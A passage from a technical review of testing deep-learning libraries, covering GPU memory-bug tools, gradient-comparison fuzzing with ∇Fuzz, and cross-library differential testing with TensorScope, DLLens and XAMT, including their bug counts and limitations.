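PyTorch and TensorFlow use closed-source NVIDIA libraries for much of their GPU work, and Python code can trigger faults in them. Li and colleagues attribute the misaligned write that GPU-Fuzz found to cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's library for sparse matrices, although no developer had confirmed the bug at the time of the paper.

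cuFuzz uses NVBit to measure coverage on the GPU, which helped it reach between 9 and 289 percent more GPU code in the five programs that call closed libraries. In the open-source programs, ordinary CPU coverage was enough. The best memory checks require recompiling the code with NVIDIA's new compiler option, which outsiders cannot do for a closed library. Padding does not separate arrays in shared memory, where fast kernels keep much of their working data.

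*Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents SCuBA, a source-code analysis tool that compares the formula for an array's size with the formulas for the positions that a kernel uses. A solver then searches for any input that would put a position outside the array. In 20 programs, SCuBA found 45 memory bugs that compute-sanitizer had missed, some because they needed particular inputs and others because one allocation held several arrays. SCuBA requires the source code of both the kernel and the CPU code that starts it, but no test input.

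Races are even harder to observe. In Singh and colleagues' tests, racecheck found both races in shared memory but none of the three in global memory. Other research tools cover global memory, and Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis suggest adding them to cuFuzz. A race may also depend on the timing of the threads. cuFuzz treats two runs through the same code as equivalent even if the threads ran in a different order, so its search isn't guided toward new orders. All five races it found recurred on repeated runs, and it may have missed others that appear only occasionally.

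## 2023 to 2026: checks from gradients and from other libraries

A memory checker cannot detect when a kernel computes the wrong number. That requires a second calculation for comparison, but the related functions that DeepREL compares may share the code that contains the mistake. From 2023, researchers looked for calculations that share less code. ∇Fuzz compares several ways of computing a gradient, while TensorScope and XAMT compare functions from different libraries.

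### Three ways to compute a gradient

A gradient measures how much a function's result changes when its input changes slightly. For a function of one number, it is the slope of the curve. Training a network requires gradients, which libraries compute by automatic differentiation. The library has a rule for the slope of each basic operation and multiplies the slopes of successive steps.

The function f(x) = (3x + 1)² can be computed in two steps. At x = 2, the first step, 3x + 1, gives 7 and has a slope of 3. The second step, squaring, gives 49 and has a slope of 2 × 7 = 14. The gradient is the product of the two slopes, 3 × 14 = 42. Forward mode multiplies the slopes from the input onwards while it computes the result. Reverse mode computes and stores the results first, then multiplies the slopes from the output back to the input. Training mainly uses reverse mode, which can compute the gradients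 for all of a network's weights in one pass.

Numerical differentiation does without the slopes of the individual steps. It runs the function at two nearby points:

f′(x) ≈ (f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε

With ε = 0.01, this gives (49.4209 − 48.5809) / 0.02 = 42. For most functions the answer is only approximate, and the method is too slow for training because it has to run the function separately for every weight. But it calls only the ordinary function, so a mistake in the gradient code cannot affect it.

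Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, combined the three methods in ∇Fuzz, named after the mathematical symbol for a gradient. Chenyuan Yang had also worked on DeepREL. ∇Fuzz tests each function as follows:

1. It generates 1,000 inputs with FreeFuzz's mutation rules.
2. It makes the same call ten times and drops the function if the results vary, because it cannot compare random results.
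3. It compares the result of an ordinary call with the results the function returns in reverse and forward mode.
4. It compares the gradients from reverse mode, forward mode and numerical differentiation.
5. If everything matches, it treats the gradient as a new function and repeats the checks, which tests second-order gradients.

Some differences between gradients are not bugs. For example, |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so it has no slope at zero. Google's library JAX returned 1 there and numerical differentiation returned 0, and both answers are acceptable. ∇Fuzz therefore checks five random points within 10⁻⁴ of the input and discards the case if the result or the numerical gradient changes too much between them. It also ignores calls whose result has a different precision from their input. For example, if a function rounds 15.9999 and 16.0001 to 16-bit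 numbers, both become 16, and the numerical slope is wrongly 0.

These filters reduced the false-positive rate of the gradient comparison from 66.7 to 22.4 percent. Checking points up to 10⁻³ away would have discarded two real PyTorch bugs.

### What ∇Fuzz found

∇Fuzz found 173 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow. Developers confirmed 144, of which 117 were new, and rejected six. They had fixed 38 by the time of the paper. Of the confirmed bugs, 107 were in automatic differentiation, and Yang and colleagues say no earlier fuzzer could detect any of these.

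One bug was in PyTorch's `rrelu`, which returns positive numbers unchanged and so has a slope of 1 for them. With certain settings, reverse mode gave a slope of 0 for an input of 0.125, while numerical differentiation correctly gave 1. A slope of 0 would prevent training from adjusting any weights that affect the result only through this function. PyTorch's developers gave the bug high priority and fixed it immediately.

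Comparing only the two automatic modes would not have been enough, because 47 of the 107 bugs affected both. For example, PyTorch's `hardshrink` replaces numbers close to zero with zero. At one setting it returns every number unchanged, so its slope should be 1 everywhere. Both modes gave 0 at one point, and only numerical differentiation exposed the error.

Asking for a gradient can change a function's ordinary result, and 65 of the 144 confirmed bugs appeared as different results. In one, a JAX function was given position −7 in a list of the numbers 1 to 5. Negative positions count from the end, so JAX added 5 and got −2, which was still out of range, and returned the first number, 1. In reverse mode it added 5 again, got 3, and returned the number at that position (counting from 0), which was 4. This bug has since been fixed.

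∇Fuzz also reached native code that earlier fuzzers had not. It ran 25.8 percent of PyTorch's C++ lines, compared with 21.1 percent for FreeFuzz. Its Python coverage was only slightly higher than FreeFuzz's, at 14.3 percent compared with 13.9, because PyTorch's gradient code is mostly in C++. One of the bugs there was a crash in `KLDivLoss`, a common measure of error in training, that occurred only when PyTorch computed its gradient. Because of the additional checks, a full PyTorch run took 25.7 hours, compared with 3.1 for FreeFuzz.

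But these checks only test whether a gradient matches its function, so they can miss errors in the function itself. Suppose a faulty kernel computed (3x + 1)² + 5. It would return 54 instead of 49 in every mode, but all three gradients would still be 42. To detect this mistake, a fuzzer needs another implementation of the function to compare against.

### TensorScope: counterparts from model converters

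CRADLE had compared whole networks across libraries written by different teams. Comparing single functions this way requires knowing which functions correspond. In *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs*, Deng, Meng and colleagues (2023) presented TensorScope, a tool that gets this information from model converters, which are programs that translate a trained network from one library's format into another's. This is not the team that built DeepREL.

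A converter contains a table that links each operation to the code for translating it. TensorScope analyses this code to find the corresponding operation, or several if no single one matches. For instance, TensorFlow's function for adjusting an image's contrast corresponds to four operations in ONNX, a shared format for networks. They compute the average brightness, subtract it from each pixel, multiply by the contrast factor and add the average back. With a factor of 2, pixels of 10, 20 and 30 become 0, 20 and 40.

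TensorScope used eight converters to find counterparts for 1,658 functions in six libraries. The team also used DeepREL to collect pairs of functions within single libraries, but discarded the many pairs in which one function simply calls the other.

TensorScope then extracts each function's input rules from its specification and source code, and compares the two counterparts' rules. An input that satisfies both sets of rules will reach the calculation in both libraries. An input that only one library accepts may expose a missing check in that library. For example, several of PaddlePaddle's linear algebra functions did not check for empty tensors, although their PyTorch counterparts did. TensorScope also tries values such as zero, negative numbers and extremes, and uses error messages to correct its rules.

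### What TensorScope found

In 72 hours of testing, TensorScope found 257 bugs, of which 230 were new. Developers had resolved 188 by the time of the paper.

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Segmentation fault | 145 |
| Abort | 18 |
| "Floating point exception" | 14 |
| Loss of precision | 46 |
| Different handling of exceptional cases | 27 |
| Wrong order of dimensions | 7 |

Of the 257 bugs, 177 were crashes, which TensorScope found without comparing results. It reports any crash, whatever the counterpart does, and the team had compiled the libraries with AddressSanitizer. Missing checks caused 158 of the bugs, so the rules and special values probably led to most of the finds. The total was also high because 100 of the crashes were in MindSpore, which FreeFuzz, DocTer and DeepREL had not tested.

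The comparison did find the other 80 bugs, but some were in the converters rather than in kernels. The converter for the contrast function averaged over the wrong dimensions for some inputs, which changed pixel values by up to 12 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another faulty conversion reduced the accuracy of MobileNet, an image classifier, from 72.3 to 68.8 percent.

Converters also cover only part of a library, because their developers focus on commonly used network layers. Li and colleagues found that converters provide counterparts for only 304 of 3,249 TensorFlow functions and 458 of 1,574 PyTorch functions. Their tool, DLLens, uses a language model to write the missing counterparts by combining functions from the other library. For example, PyTorch has no equivalent of TensorFlow's `is_non_decreasing`, but DLLens can sort the numbers in PyTorch and check whether their order has changed. This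 comparison exposes the wrong answer for 10 and 9 that DeepREL had missed. DLLens found counterparts for 1,401 functions, 84 percent more than the converters provide. It detected 71 bugs, of which developers confirmed 59.

### XAMT: matching names and arguments

*XAMT* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) matches functions without a converter. The first version looked for counterparts of PyTorch functions in four other libraries by comparing names and descriptions, much as DeepREL does. In August 2026, Duan and colleagues published an extended version that covers PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, JAX, MindSpore, PaddlePaddle and Chainer, and no longer needs one library as the reference.

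The new version replaces similarity scores with a hand-made list of equivalent names. The list maps PyTorch's `clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value`, which both limit numbers to a range, to "clip". XAMT likewise assigns 111 argument names to 24 roles, with `dim`, `axis` and `axes` all assigned to "axis". Sometimes a value also needs translating. If one library's sorting function has an argument `descending` and another's has `ascending`, XAMT must pass True to one and False to the other.

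This produced 765 candidate groups. XAMT then took each pair of functions from different libraries in the same group and ran both on one input with no extreme values, infinity or NaN. It accepted the pair if both calls succeeded and the corresponding numbers in their outputs differed by no more than 0.001.

| Outcome | Pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 11,591 | Both calls returned matching results |
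| Skipped | 7,163 | XAMT could not construct a call that suited both functions |
| Rejected | 1,448 | A call failed, or the results differed |
| Total | 20,202 | |

Of the rejected pairs, 1,264 failed to run normally and 184 returned different results. A real bug could cause a rejection, as in DeepREL, so the team examined the 184 by hand. They found no convincing bugs, only unsuitable pairs, different defaults and acceptable numerical differences. XAMT had correctly excluded 96 percent of a separate sample of 50 rejected pairs. Most of the skipped pairs reflect unfinished work on XAMT, which had no supported way of making the call for 62 percent of a sample of 50.

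XAMT next combines the passing pairs into groups and runs each whole group again, because small differences add up. If three functions return 1.0000, 1.0008 and 1.0016, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are too far apart to match. The 676 final groups contain 2,563 functions, and 444 of the groups include functions from at least three libraries.

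One input is weak evidence that two functions are equivalent, and DeepREL used up to 100 inputs. But the hand-made names make false matches less likely. All 50 accepted pairs the team examined were comparable, and 100 sampled groups also agreed on a second ordinary input.

### Searching for disagreement

XAMT spends 60 seconds on each group, changing inputs and favouring changes that make the results diverge. For n functions that return results y₁ to yₙ with mean ȳ, it calculates

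score = (average of ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²) / (‖ȳ‖² + mε)

Here m is the number of finite elements in a result and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two libraries return 1.00 and 1.10, the mean is 1.05 and each result is 0.05 away from it. The score is 0.05² / 1.05², or about 0.0023. A change counts as an improvement if it raises the score by at least 0.001. After 20 changes without an improvement, XAMT starts again from a new input.

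The score only guides the search. For results near 1, the score improves on its value at perfect agreement only when the gap reaches about 0.06, but XAMT already reports a gap of just over 0.001 as an inconsistency. With these settings, the score can lead XAMT towards a disagreement it has not yet reported only if the results are small.

The measured benefit of the guided search was nevertheless large. Random changes found only 47 of the 72 problems that the guided search had found. This comparison favours the guided search because it counts only the problems that search found, and random changes might have found others. Removing extreme values, infinity and NaN from the inputs reduced the number found from 72 to 50.

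Reports come from two oracles. The crash oracle reports a crash in one library if at least one other library handles the same input successfully. The inconsistency oracle compares all successful results and reports different shapes, NaN or infinity in different places, infinities with different signs, and finite numbers that differ by more than 0.001.

### What XAMT found

The team reproduced 72 discrepancies and reported them all. Four were crashes and 68 were inconsistent results.

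| Library | Fixed | Confirmed but not yet fixed | Pending | Other outcome | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindSpore | 0 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| JAX | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| PaddlePaddle | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 12 |
| Keras | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| PyTorch | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| TensorFlow | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Chainer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 2 | 41 | 6 | 72 |

Developers confirmed 25 of the 31 reports they decided on. The total of 72 is much less certain, because more than a third of the reports concern MindSpore, whose developers had not yet answered any of them.

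Some of the bugs that developers have fixed were plain errors. TensorFlow's inverse error function returned infinity instead of about 3.83 for the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1. Keras's `isclose` returned false when comparing infinity with itself, probably because subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. JAX's `toeplitz`, which builds a matrix with the same value along each diagonal, filled the entire matrix with NaN when the value for the main diagonal was NaN.

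To see whether simpler checks would have found these problems, Duan and colleagues reran 60 of the inconsistent cases. Fifty could run on both a CPU and a GPU, and none gave different results on the two devices. FreeFuzz's comparison would therefore have missed the problems on these inputs, though other inputs might have exposed some of them. Errors in code above the kernels would produce this pattern, because the same code runs on either device. Duan and colleagues do not report how many of the 72 were in native code.

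The team also ran FreeFuzz and DeepREL, with their own inputs and oracles, on the functions they could test. FreeFuzz rediscovered 2 of 15 applicable defects and DeepREL 1 of 11, with one unclear case for each. Only 12 of the reports concern PyTorch or TensorFlow, so FreeFuzz's 15 presumably include some in Keras functions. Both rates are low, but the samples are small and contain only defects that XAMT had found. Nobody measured how many of FreeFuzz's or DeepREL's bugs XAMT would find.

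XAMT and TensorScope have little overlap. The eight converters contain the complete relation needed for only 7 of the 72 cases and part of it for another 22.

### Which lines the coverage figure counts

XAMT covered 25.18 percent of PyTorch's lines when given 12 hours in total for all seven libraries. The 2026 paper does not specify whether these are lines of Python, C++ or both. In the 2025 paper, Duan and colleagues say they measured both, but they give a single percentage for each library without explaining how they combined the two.

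Comparison with other work does not establish which code the 2025 paper's coverage figures measure. The paper reports 13.82 percent for FreeFuzz on PyTorch, which is close to the 13.9 percent of Python lines that Yang and colleagues measured and far from their 21.1 percent for C++. But its TensorFlow figure, 20.15 percent, lies between their 30.1 percent for Python and 9.8 percent for C++. The paper's figures therefore do not show that XAMT ran a quarter of PyTorch's native code.

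### When agreement and disagreement mislead

VistaFuzz found the same overflow in seven libraries, which shows that independent teams can make the same mistake. Libraries can also share code. In XAMT's tests, Keras ran on top of TensorFlow, so a fault in a TensorFlow kernel could affect both.

Disagreement between libraries is also ambiguous. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025), which tests whole networks, uses a vote that blames the library whose output differs from the others. XAMT's developers do not treat the majority as correct and instead check the documentation or a separate numerical library. In an example from the 2025 paper, PyTorch sorted a list of numbers into one order and four other libraries sorted it into another. The list contained equal or nearly equal numbers, and either order is correct for equal numbers,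 so the vote alone does not show that PyTorch was wrong. Library developers confirmed this report, but they considered three of the study's 17 discrepancies acceptable.

Libraries can also follow different conventions where mathematics gives no answer. For the arccosine of 2, which is undefined for real numbers, PyTorch returned NaN and TensorFlow returned a huge negative number. TensorScope's developers counted this as a bug because a program moved from one library to the other would behave differently. Someone who used only TensorFlow might simply consider the input undefined.

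The fixed tolerance causes errors because it doesn't scale with the result. A difference of 0.001 is negligible if the result is 1,000, but if the correct result is 0.00001, a kernel could return a number 50 times too large without being reported. Few of XAMT's findings depend on the exact limit, since 60 of the 68 inconsistencies remained when the team raised it to 0.01.

Finally, many functions have no counterpart in another library. XAMT's groups contain 480 PyTorch functions, while other fuzzers list nearly 1,600. Some of the rest are duplicates or need a better adapter. For an operation that only one library offers, DLLens can sometimes build a substitute from other functions. Otherwise, a fuzzer has to use checks within that library.

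### Why these checks seldom find memory errors

XAMT's inputs are unlikely to expose a missing check. It chooses indices that fit the tensor and keeps shapes compatible, because otherwise the libraries would reject most calls and leave no results to compare. Extreme values and NaN test the arithmetic, but an illegal memory access usually requires a bad index or mismatched sizes.

Even with such an input, the oracles could miss the fault. Suppose one library has the faulty `pick_row`, which reads past the end of its table, and another correctly raises an exception. Only one call succeeds, so XAMT has no second result to compare and reports nothing. TensorScope treats the exception as a sign of an invalid test. DeepREL would expose the missing check by comparing the statuses of the two calls.

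If both calls succeed, comparing their results can detect an illegal read that changes a result, but not a write that damages only other data. FreeFuzz's comparison has the same limitation. XAMT's tests also ran on CPUs wherever possible, so its comparisons provide little evidence about memory errors in CUDA kernels.
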